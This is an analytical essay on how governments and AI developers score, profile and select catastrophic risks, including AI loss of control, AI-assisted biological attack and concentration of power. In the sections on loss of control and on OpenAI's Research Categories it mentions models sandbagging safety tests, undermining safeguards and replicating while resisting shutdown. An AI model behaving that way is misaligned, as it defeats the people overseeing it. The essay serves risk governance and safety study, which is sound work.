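The British government has scored national emergencies on several dimensions for years, and has changed how it combines the scores. According to its *National risk register of civil emergencies*, the overall impact of a risk was once the mean of five scores from 0 to 5, which gives each score a weight of 0.2. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the government's crisis unit, told the Covid-19 public inquiry that the five dimensions in the 2016 assessment were deaths, casualties, economic harm, social disruption and psychological impact (Hargreaves, 2023, *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves*).

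Equal weights are not neutral. A bloodless seizure of power would score zero for deaths and casualties, so its overall score could not exceed 3 out of 5, even if it scored the maximum on everything else.

In 2019 officials moved to seven dimensions: human welfare, behavior, the economy, essential services, the environment, security and international relations. Most of these have several indicators. An official method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) groups deaths, casualties, evacuation and emergency shelter under human welfare. Before the change, deaths and casualties carried two fifths of the total weight, and if officials had kept taking a plain average, the regrouping alone would have reduced that share to less than a seventh.

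For each risk, the responsible department scores a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that experts consider plausible. This stops officials from comparing a mild flood with an extreme cyberattack. Experts from outside the department then challenge the scores, and each score has a confidence rating.

UK Government officials combine the seven scores into one overall impact score, but neither the 2025 register nor the 2026 guide gives a formula. The guide describes overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions, which suggests something closer to a maximum than an average. A change in the 2026 edition also suggests this. The impact score for a failure of the water supply rose from 1 in the 2025 register to 5 after further analysis of the effects on essential services. If only the score for essential services changed, an equally weighted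 average of the seven scores could have risen by no more than 5/7 of a level.

ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice service, tells organizations to rate a risk in seven impact areas and take the highest rating as the overall one. This method needs no weights, and low ratings in other areas cannot dilute a single terrible harm. But it ignores how many areas a risk affects, and it puts the value judgments about how harms compare back into the anchors that define each rating.

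### Several sets of weights in the Netherlands

*Working with Scenarios, Risk Assessment and Capabilities*, a 2009 method guide from Dutch officials, has ten criteria grouped under five vital interests: territorial security, physical safety, the economy, the environment, and social and political stability. Experts rate each scenario on each criterion at one of five levels, from limited to catastrophic. Analysts then total the scores with equal weights, and again with sets of weights that favor different interests, to see which scenarios change rank.

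A scenario that stays near the top under every set of weights deserves attention whatever one's politics. If a scenario rises only when political stability is weighted heavily, analysts can tell ministers that the decision is theirs. Any one set of weights may be arbitrary, as critics complain, but a ranking that holds across a wide range of sets doesn't depend on which one is chosen. Analysts still need to defend the range they test, because almost any ranking will look robust if they try only mild variations.

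The Dutch criteria are also better than the British ones for scoring a concentration of power, because one of the ten is damage to the democratic system. None of Britain's seven dimensions specifically covers this, and changing their weights can't make up for the gap, although some of the harm might be counted under security or public behavior.

### Risk matrices and Cox's critique

A weighted total measures only harm, but ranking risks also requires their likelihood. Adding likelihood as another criterion would break the independence condition, because a high chance of a trivial event is not alarming. The usual solution is a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. British officials place each risk in one of 25 cells. In the method paper from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the cells are green, yellow, amber or red, and a red risk probably needs its own plan,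 while generic plans may be enough for others.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox judged risk matrices against expected loss, which is probability multiplied by harm. He showed that even a careful matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. If the more likely risks tend to be less harmful, the matrix can rank them less accurately than a random ordering would.

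For example, suppose we measure probability and harm from 0 to 1 and split each at 0.5 to make a grid of four cells. A risk is high if both values are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if both are below. Suppose also that probability and harm add up to 0.75 for every risk.

| Risk | Probability | Harm | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
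| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Risk B has more than twice the expected loss of the other two, but the matrix ranks it last. Every medium risk on this line has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a manager who followed the matrix would always do worse than one who chose at random.

As in this case, worse disasters are normally rarer. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American research organization RAND, puts the interval between asteroid impacts at about 100 years for objects that could devastate a city, 100,000 years for a country and 10 million years for the globe.

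The best reply to Cox is E. S. Levine's proposal, in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012), to use logarithmic axes, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one before. Risks with equal expected loss then lie along straight diagonals, and a designer can color the cells to match. Britain's matrix has such axes, with each level of likelihood and of deaths about five times the one before.

Logarithmic axes limit the errors but do not remove them. On the British scale, a 4.9 percent chance of 200 deaths scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for deaths. A 5.1 percent chance of 45 deaths scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for deaths, so it ranks higher, even though it has 2.3 expected deaths and the first risk has 9.8. In the middle of the grid, expected deaths for two risks in the same cell can differ by at most a factor of about 25. That precision may be good enough for deciding which risks to study further.

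The top row has no ceiling, so the limit does not apply there. According to Hargreaves, officials in 2019 planned for an influenza pandemic with 820,000 deaths. On the 2025 anchors, that pandemic and an accident with 1,001 deaths both score 5 for fatalities. Most of the AI catastrophes that worry researchers would fall in this row, where the matrix is worst at distinguishing risks.

Using different time periods also distorts the comparison. British officials estimate the likelihood of attacks over two years, and of accidents and natural hazards over five, because malicious threats change faster, but they plot them all on one axis. An attack with a 4 percent chance in two years scores 3 for likelihood, while a flood with a 6 percent chance in five years scores 4. If its yearly rate stayed constant, the attack would have a nearly 10 percent chance over five years. Readers of the chart would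 therefore tend to underrate an AI-assisted biological attack relative to a natural hazard.

Defenders also say that a matrix is a tool for sorting and discussion, and that the realistic alternative in many organizations is unaided intuition. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for use by companies that aim to build AI with human-level abilities. Risk matrices were among the three they strongly recommended, because matrices let companies compare risks and set priorities. They also advised companies to combine several techniques and warned that even all ten together would not be enough for catastrophic risks. Nijs Jan Duijm, in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (2015), favored plotting risks on continuous axes instead of in cells, which still displays them visually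 but loses less information. The British register partly does this for individual risks, with lines that show how uncertain each position is.

These replies justify using the matrix for a first sorting of risks, but Cox's point still applies to anyone who uses one to divide a budget. Analysts who know the probability and the harm well enough to choose the right cell with confidence can usually multiply the two instead of using a matrix.

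### Where governments have put AI

Both a weighted total and a matrix need inputs that governments have been reluctant to provide for AI. The UK government keeps chronic risks such as AI off its matrix because it considers the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for systemic, long-lasting dangers. It studies them by working through possible futures and the links between systems. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) groups 26 such risks, including the use and capability of AI, into seven themes.

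This arrangement fits slow economic and social change better than a sudden loss of control. An AI system that nobody can shut down would seem to be an acute risk, since it would call for an emergency response. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), the Cabinet Office minister, made no commitment in his written reply, *Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed instead to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include them. The July 2026 edition left AI's classification unchanged.

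Large chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are in the catastrophic row of the 2025 national matrix. Loss of control is in the science department's register. A lasting concentration of power has no obvious entry. The closest is interference in the democratic process, which the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced in July. Britain has seven scored dimensions and a common matrix, but it has not published a ranking of the three running cases.

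A 2022 US law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The agencies asked RAND for help, and Willis and colleagues compared AI with nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

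Their summary table lists each hazard's most significant consequences, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence, but does not combine them into a score. The entries show why a sum would have been hard to defend. They give a supervolcanic eruption an annual probability of 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.2 percent over the 30 years the law covers. Estimates for a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent. They give no figure for AI and call the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain", partly because it depends on decisions people have yet to make about safety and use.

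Willis and colleagues were more definite about consequences. AI could amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilize social, economic and political systems or critical infrastructure, and might leave humanity disempowered. A chart of the evidence for each hazard therefore has separate entries for AI's effect on existing risks and for a highly general AI system with the wrong goals. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling for either the likelihood or the consequences of AI risk. They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising, but that uncertainties about AI made it hard to determine how much AI's share of that risk would change.

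The gap also affected their advice. They listed ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, such as pausing development until safety protocols exist, and ways to interrupt one, such as keeping the ability to roll a system back. They marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain to plan for. For global catastrophic risks in general, they recommended federal research to reduce the uncertainty, detailed plans where the evidence is adequate, and flexible planning where the uncertainty cannot be resolved.

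The Act calls for a new report only every ten years, so the next one is due in the 2030s. The evidence on AI is changing much faster than that. For instance, the year after RAND published its report, the MIT panel estimated the kind of numbers that Willis and colleagues had declined to give, though it relied on expert opinion alone.

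## Describing each risk by its characteristics without a total score

A total score is little help to a government deciding what to do about each risk it has ranked. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied on mean severity, but they require quite different responses. A developer can reduce the danger from a model's capabilities by testing for them and holding the model back. Reducing the danger from a race between developers requires a measure such as an agreement that rival companies or countries trust each other to keep.

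Supporters of risk profiles therefore stop before the addition, because a risk's individual values are what point to a remedy. One AI developer's safety framework shows what adding can hide. The developer scores each hazard from 1 to 64 with the formula

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Because the formula adds duration to speed, a permanent harm that arrives slowly can score the same as a brief harm that arrives at once. For example, a government that entrenches itself over ten years could tie with a sudden power cut that lasts an afternoon. A profile would list duration and speed separately, so a reader could see that the entrenched government calls for constitutional safeguards and the power cut for backup generators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also criticizes the formula, because the developer does not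 make clear how it scores each component.

### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin's 2025 framework describes catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions, most of which have two opposite values, and attaches risk management measures to each value. The measures mentioned below are examples.

*Intent* is whether anyone means to cause the harm. A terrorist who releases a pathogen does, while a company whose data centers add to carbon emissions does not. Deliberate harm calls for defenses, such as identity checks on customers, that account for an opponent looking for ways around them. Incident reports are more useful for accidental harm, because the people involved usually want to prevent a repeat.

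*Competency* distinguishes harm caused by a capable actor from harm caused by one that fails at its task. An AI system has to plan well to take over a country, whereas one that misreads a sensor and shuts down a power grid does harm because it works badly. Limiting dangerous abilities addresses the first kind of harm, and improving reliability addresses the second.

*Entity* is whether a human or an AI system takes the harmful action. The threat of prison may deter a person, but for an AI system, developers have to rely on training, restricted permissions and the ability to shut it down.

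*Polarity* is whether the harm comes from one agent or from many interacting agents. Chin's historical parallel is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when a single large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading programs. Almost $1 trillion in market value disappeared and mostly returned in less than half an hour. Testing each program alone might have revealed nothing wrong, so the remedy has to address how the programs interact, for example by automatically halting trading.

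*Linearity* is whether harm follows a traceable chain of causes or emerges from accumulation and feedback. An attack is linear, since it has steps and a defender can block one of them. Tension between two rival states is nonlinear, since it can turn a small incident into a war and nobody can predict which one. For nonlinear risks, slack and early warning are more useful than a barrier at any one point.

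*Reach* is whether the harm stays with those involved in making and using AI or falls on outsiders. Chin's example of externalized harm is again carbon emissions. The historical parallel is the chemicals in refrigerators that damaged the ozone layer and harmed people who had never bought a refrigerator. Governments responded with a treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Outsiders need such protection because the people who profit are not the ones harmed.

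*Order* is whether the harm results directly from AI or from people's reactions to it. A war that grows out of a race to build AI is a second-order harm. It can start without any AI system malfunctioning or even being in use, so diplomats can do more about it than software testers can.

Chin codes six risks in this way. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
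| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Cyber offense | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalized | First |
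| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalized | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalized | Second |

### From hazard to harm

The other half of the framework is a set of pathway models, which trace one scenario for each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences. In the biological scenario, the hazard is a biological design tool, an AI model that helps researchers design things such as proteins. A developer builds and releases the tool. A malicious person uses it to help design a biological agent, then produces and releases the agent, and people fall ill and die.

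A safeguard can go at any of these steps. The developer can limit what the tool can do, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a suspicious customer, and governments can reduce the chance that an outbreak becomes a pandemic or the number of people it kills. Chin compares the scenario with the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and the skill to grow, dry and store spores. The fear is that AI will let people with much less equipment and skill do something similar.

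The pathways are most informative when compared, because the best place to intervene differs between them. In a sudden loss of control, nearly all the useful measures come before the system exists. Chin suggests halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research, since people could do little to stop a hostile superintelligence afterwards. In the gradual version, AI systems with broad abilities displace workers until many people can no longer afford basic needs. Society wants those abilities, so most measures have to come later, in how employers adopt AI and how people without jobs get an income. For environmental harm, the hazard is the data center, and no single event triggers the damage.

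### Where the coding runs into trouble

The rows for CBRN weapons and cyber offense differ only on entity, where one is marked "variable", which includes humans. A cyberattack by a person therefore has the same profile as a biological attack by a person, even though the two need different defenses, such as software patches for a power grid and vaccines for a pandemic. Chin uses the dimensions to find measures that work across many risks, such as controlling who can use a powerful model, and relies on the pathways for measures specific to each risk. This division is reasonable, but the profile alone distinguishes risks less well than a reader might expect from its seven columns.

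AI-enabled surveillance is a harder case for the defender. Chin notes that its dimensions are similar to those of CBRN weapons but its pathway is very different. In both cases capable humans do deliberate harm, but the usual measures against misuse rely on a government to enforce them, and with surveillance the government may be the one misusing the technology. The seven dimensions don't cover whether the perpetrator controls the police and the courts. They also don't cover whether the harm is reversible, so a permanent dictatorship would have the same profile as a temporary one.

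Chin also codes CBRN attacks and sudden loss of control as internalized. This is odd because most victims of a pandemic, or of human extinction, would have had no part in making or selling AI. These harms should count as externalized by the same standard as carbon emissions. Perhaps Chin means reach to separate side effects of producing AI from harm done by the systems themselves. The coding makes sense on that reading, but reach then largely duplicates order and no longer helps a regulator identify who needs protection.

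Chin's discussion and summary table disagree about gradual loss of control. The table classifies it as competent and first-order, while the discussion treats both characteristics as variable. This may be a slip, and Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. But the difference matters to anyone using the method, because a risk's order helps determine whether to approach developers or policymakers. Having several people classify the same risks independently would show how often such differences arise. Nine of the table's 42 entries are already "variable", and anyone looking up the remedy for one of these has to consider the measures for both values.

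Chin states that the framework assigns neither probability nor severity, and lists estimating both for each pathway as future work. A minister with money for one program therefore can't use the framework to choose between biosecurity and diplomacy. A defender of the framework would answer that making this choice is a separate task, best done after someone has worked out what each program would consist of.

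### Klinke and Renn's risk classes

An older scheme covers some of what Chin leaves out. The German risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn published it in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2002, mainly with environmental and technological dangers in mind. They describe a risk by its damage and probability, how uncertain those are, how widely the damage would spread, how long it would last, whether anyone could reverse it, and how long it would take to appear. They also consider whether the people who bear the risk get the benefits, and how strongly the public might react.

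This many criteria could produce a huge number of combinations, so Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, group risks by their most extreme qualities. Ordinary risks, which are well understood and reversible, need no class, and multiplying probability by damage is good enough for them. The rest fall into six classes with names from Greek mythology.

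| Class | Damage | Probability | Distinctive feature | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damocles | High | Low | Disaster is unlikely but possible at any time | Nuclear power, dams |
| Cyclops | High | Uncertain | Only the damage is well known | Earthquakes, new infectious diseases |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Neither side is well known | Sudden climate shifts |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Damage is widespread, lasting and irreversible, and often noticed late | Some human interventions in the environment |
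| Cassandra | High | High | A long delay leads people to ignore the danger | Climate change, loss of species |
| Medusa | Low | Low | The public fears it far more than experts do | Electromagnetic fields |

Each pair of classes has its own kind of strategy. For Damocles and Cyclops, the strategy is science-based. Experts try to determine the probability, and governments reduce the potential for disaster and build resilience. Cyclops risks also need some precaution. For Pythia and Pandora, precaution comes first, which means containing the risk and developing substitutes before the evidence is complete. Cassandra and Medusa call for public discussion, which should raise awareness of Cassandra risks and build trust around Medusa risks.

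Klinke and Renn also specify who should take part in the decision. Experts can debate the facts of a Damocles risk among themselves. For Pythia and Pandora risks, stakeholders and public interest groups should help decide how much uncertainty to accept in exchange for the benefits. For Cassandra and Medusa risks, the affected public should also help weigh the criteria against each other. The scheme therefore keeps the weights of the previous method, but leaves them to be set later by the people who will live with the result.

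Klinke and Renn designed their classes to exclude accidents, such as car crashes, that are each small but together have many victims because the technology is so widely used. The classes would exclude AI-enabled fraud for the same reason.

Kristensen, Aven and Ford (2006), in *A new perspective on Renn and Klinke's approach to risk evaluation*, objected to the foundations of that approach and proposed a different set of characteristics. They wanted analysts to describe the possible consequences in observable quantities, along with the uncertainty about the future values of those quantities. For a takeover, that might mean the number of people under the regime and the number of years it lasts. This would make disagreements easier to identify, because two analysts can both say "irreversible" when one means thirty years and the other means forever. Aven and Renn (2020) later suggested changes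 to Renn's related division of risk problems into simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous ones.

### Sorting the three running cases

The following placements are an illustration; Klinke and Renn did not classify AI risks.

An AI-assisted biological attack is the easiest risk to classify. Klinke and Renn put nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in their Cyclops class, because human behavior makes their probability uncertain while the potential for disaster is fairly well known. AI would make the probability even harder to estimate, but the remedies would be familiar: better intelligence on who might attack, and hospitals and vaccines to limit the damage.

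A sudden loss of control seems to belong under Pythia, because both the probability and the damage are uncertain. Someone convinced that it would end in extinction would choose Cyclops instead, since the damage would then be known. The literature supports the wider range. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, plotted 12 published scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. They used economic impact as a proxy and arbitrary axes from 0 to 100. From the plot they derived three degrees:

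- *Deviation* causes some harm but falls short of the economic damage that US agencies use to define a national-level event.
- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Chin's single row for sudden loss of control has no column separating an expensive but bounded failure from extinction. Stix and colleagues make this distinction, but like Chin they don't estimate likelihoods, and they leave out gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) studies how outsiders might detect a loss of control from public information. It adopts the three degrees because even a chatbot that gets around one of its safety rules is technically out of control, and the signs of that look nothing like the signs of a national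 emergency.

A lasting concentration of power fits Pandora's box best because the damage would be widespread and hard to undo, and people might recognize it only once it was in place. The precautionary strategy would mean limiting how much power any one company or agency could gain and keeping alternative suppliers of AI in business. An analyst who thinks such an outcome likely but slow would call it a Cassandra risk and begin with a public campaign. In Chin's terms, a general who seizes power with AI-enabled surveillance has a profile close to that of a bioterrorist, while the dominance of a handful of companies through ordinary competition looks more like gradual loss of control.

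Whether an analyst classes a risk as Pythia or Cyclops, or as Pandora or Cassandra, depends on what the analyst believes about its probability and damage. Klinke and Renn don't ask for a full estimate of either, only a judgment that each is low, high or unknown, but for AI even those judgments are disputed.

### Finer profiles and their critics

Researchers have since built profiles for narrower purposes. *RiskNet* (2026) labels incidents in the news by entity, intent and timing (before or after an AI system's release), as Slattery and colleagues had already done for risks in *The AI risk repository* (2024). Each label has two values, which gives eight causal types, so researchers can count, for example, how many incidents involved unintended harm by an AI system already in use. The dataset also gives each incident one of the four risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. Researchers can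 evidently give an incident an overall rating and still keep its profile.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, describes human attackers in much more detail than Chin's "competent" label does. It uses six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A resentful biologist may have the knowledge and little else, whereas a state has laboratories and can wait for years. Chin's coding treats them alike, although a safeguard that stops the biologist may barely slow the state.

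Loss of control can also be subdivided. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) collects distinctions from the literature, including one between active loss, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. This distinction is separate from Chin's between sudden and gradual loss of control. It affects the choice of remedy, because stronger containment helps against a system that resists its operators but does little if the operators have stopped paying attention.

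Two works criticize the categories that analysts start from. *AgentDoG* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act on a user's behalf, objects to lists that put "prompt injection" next to "unauthorized access". Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads, is a source of trouble, while unauthorized access is something the system then does. The paper proposes recording the source, the failure and the resulting harm separately. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) likewise says that most taxonomies mix up risks with their causes and the ways they appear. Chin's six risks are open to this objection. "Environmental" refers to what is harmed, "cyber offense" to a means of attack, and "geopolitical" to a condition that could lead to several of the others. Chin concedes that real risks interact, giving the example of an AI race that ends with an authoritarian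 regime launching a cyberattack on autonomous weapons.

A deeper objection concerns the pathways. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk-based regulation assumes that causes are stable and that rules don't change how the system itself behaves, and that neither assumption holds for AI in a competitive society. For instance, if one country slows its developers, a rival may speed up, so the safeguard changes the pathway it was supposed to block. Chin labels geopolitical risk as non-linear but still has to draw it as a sequence, from an AI race to tension to war. The diagram is still useful for finding places to act, as long as nobody uses it to predict what will happen after they act.

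Chin also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a broader review that leaves this problem unsolved. It lists non-linear dynamics and unknown risks among the things that existing techniques capture poorly, and repeats Koessler and Schuett's warning that a taxonomy can look more complete than it is. The review finds that many companies concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less systematic attention to where it is deployed and what it has access to. Chin's seven dimensions omit deployment and access too. Stix and colleagues would have policymakers act on these factors first, because an operator can withdraw a permission before anyone has settled how dangerous the model is.

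## Selecting risks by pass-or-fail criteria

A risk profile helps a developer decide how to handle a risk, but not whether the risk deserves special treatment. Before testing a new model, the developer has to decide which risks justify months of special testing and perhaps a canceled release. Several large developers decide this with a few pass-or-fail criteria and put the risks that meet them on a short list. For each listed risk, the developer sets capability thresholds and promises to apply safeguards once a model reaches them.

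### The case for a short list

Preparing for even one risk takes a lot of work. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI tests it on five stages of the process, from the idea to the release of the agent. Specialists write the tests, and some questions call for laboratory studies or outside assessors. The company has to repeat the evaluation for each major new model. A team that tried to do this for all 24 risks in the MIT survey would probably do most of it badly.

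The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, defends the short list on similar grounds. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out that nuclear energy, finance and national security also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. It adds that governments worldwide generally recognize the dangers on the short lists, while views of other AI harms may vary with culture. A company can more easily justify stopping a release over the risk of a bioweapon than over images that only some countries consider offensive.

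Pass-or-fail criteria also let a developer avoid weighing different kinds of harm against each other. The developer tests each risk separately, so it doesn't have to decide how many deaths equal a stolen election, or whether cyberattacks are worse than epidemics. If both meet the criteria, it prepares for both. But the developer still does some weighing when it defines its terms. For example, OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not count lost political freedom.

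### The criteria

Meta published four criteria for selecting risks in its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. OpenAI followed in April with five criteria and credited Meta's framework as one of its sources. In June, the Frontier Model Forum described four features that its members' selected risks tend to share.

| Criterion | Meta | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | There is a causal pathway to the outcome, with a scenario that testers can simulate | There is a causal pathway to severe harm | There is a credible pathway, even if the event is unlikely |
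| Measurable | No separate criterion | Tests of the model can closely track the potential for harm | No separate criterion |
| Severe | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
| New | Not achievable with the tools of 2021 and without generative AI | Not achievable with the tools of 2021 and without frontier AI | A greater risk than existing tools, such as search engines, already create |
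| Fast or permanent | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | The same | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible |

OpenAI's main addition is that a risk must be measurable. Meta partly covered this by requiring a scenario that testers can simulate, but OpenAI wants evaluations whose results rise and fall with the danger.

Under OpenAI's "net new" criterion, an outcome counts as new if it was previously out of reach at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. Terrorists have made biological weapons without AI, but an attack by a novice can still be new, even if a trained microbiologist could always have carried it out. The criterion compares outcomes with what was possible at a fixed date. If developers instead compared each model with whatever was already available, last year's chatbots would count as existing tools, and the risk would seem to shrink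 as AI spread.

"Instantaneous or irremediable" is the only criterion in OpenAI's list that a risk can meet in either of two ways. A slow harm can meet it if nobody could repair the damage, and so can a sudden harm that people could repair.

The Forum's four features are less strict than the companies' criteria. The Forum calls safety frameworks "especially valuable" for risks that have all four, but does not bar members from including risks that have only three. All of its members' frameworks cover at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behavior by AI systems.

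### What follows from requiring all five

If c₁ to c₅ are 1 when a risk meets a criterion and 0 when it doesn't, OpenAI's rule amounts to

selected = c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × c₅.

Multiplying the scores gives zero if any one of them is zero, no matter how high the others are. In a weighted sum, a high score could make up for a low one.

Pass-or-fail criteria can exclude a risk even if it is very severe. OpenAI tracked nuclear weapons in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but not in the 2025 version. It explained that a company can't fully study nuclear weapons development alone because much of the necessary information is classified, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and special equipment. Cyberattacks stayed on the list because a company can test a model's hacking skills on its own computers, though few people would call a nuclear explosion less severe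 than a cyberattack.

OpenAI softened the rule by creating Research Categories for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. These categories include nuclear and radiological weapons, *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a safety test), undermining safeguards, acting for long periods without human direction, and *autonomous replication* (surviving, spreading and resisting shutdown). OpenAI studies these abilities and may later move them to the main list. Some already affect OpenAI's requirements. For example, if a model passes a capability threshold in a tracked area and can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI requires the case for those safeguards to hold despite that ability.

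Requiring a risk to meet every criterion also keeps out unsuitable risks more reliably than it lets in suitable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers judge each of the five criteria correctly 90 percent of the time and that their errors are independent. A risk that meets all five then passes with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so reviewers wrongly exclude it about 41 percent of the time. They wrongly include a risk that should fail on exactly one criterion only 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7 percent, of the time. This makes sense if the main danger is giving a safety team more risks than it can handle well, but less sense if overlooking one catastrophe would be worse than preparing for several that never happen.

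Risks that nobody has thought of yet can't pass, because no one can describe a causal pathway for them. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, favors treating these "unknown unknowns" as a separate threat category. The review also expresses regret that OpenAI dropped the levels "low" and "medium", keeping only "high" and "critical", since the lower levels helped people think about how dangerous a model was. OpenAI's reason was that the lower levels had played no part in its decisions.

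### The European route

The European Union selects risks partly by law. Under its AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the businesses and people who use the model. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss in euros.

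Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories select risks in two ways.

They must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offense
- harmful manipulation, which includes the use of AI to distort people's behavior on a large scale or undermine elections

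They must also look for other systemic risks that their model could create. A signatory starts with the five areas in the Act's definition, lists possible risks in each, examines their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. The Code repeats the three parts of the legal definition as essential characteristics and adds six that contribute to a risk's being systemic:

- *Dependence on capability*: the risk grows as models become more capable.
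- *Dependence on reach*: the risk grows as more people use the model.
- *High velocity*: the harm can arrive faster than anyone can respond.
- *Compounding or cascading effects*: the harm can set off others, as when a cyberattack on a power grid shuts down hospitals.
- *Difficulty of reversal*: repair would take extraordinary effort or be impossible.
- *Asymmetric impact*: a few people or events can cause harm out of all proportion to their number.

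The European Code also includes a strict test, since a risk must have all three essential characteristics, but it doesn't need any particular one of the other six. OpenAI would reject a slow, repairable harm under its fifth criterion, while a signatory to the Code could still find it systemic because it spreads widely and sets off further harms. The Code also doesn't require that a test for the danger already exist. This flexibility makes the results less predictable, because two developers could agree on all the facts about a risk and still disagree about whether it is systemic. The four risks that the Code specifies limit how far their lists can differ.

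### The three running cases

The table applies OpenAI's criteria to the three cases. OpenAI has published verdicts only on broader areas, so the entries are an interpretation.

| Criterion | AI-assisted biological attack | Sudden loss of control | Lasting concentration of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Severe | Yes | Yes, if the system does great harm | Not without deaths or economic damage |
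| New | Yes, for attackers without expert skills | Yes | Disputed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably | Yes | Yes, if permanent |

The biological attack, in which a novice uses a model's help to make and release a known pathogen, meets the criteria most easily. Testers can measure how much the model helps, and the attack in the earlier example kills 20,000 people. Only the last criterion needs some interpretation, since an epidemic takes weeks to spread and vaccines or quarantine might contain it. OpenAI evidently considers these remedies too weak, because it warns that a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, with few safeguards available to society.

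OpenAI's list covers loss of control indirectly, through *AI self-improvement*, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. New abilities could appear so fast that people can no longer oversee or control the systems. OpenAI can measure research speed, and one indicator is whether AI produces a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. However, research speed is a proxy, and a system could escape control without improving itself. OpenAI puts that possibility under autonomous replication, a Research Category, because it considers the threat model too immature for the main list.

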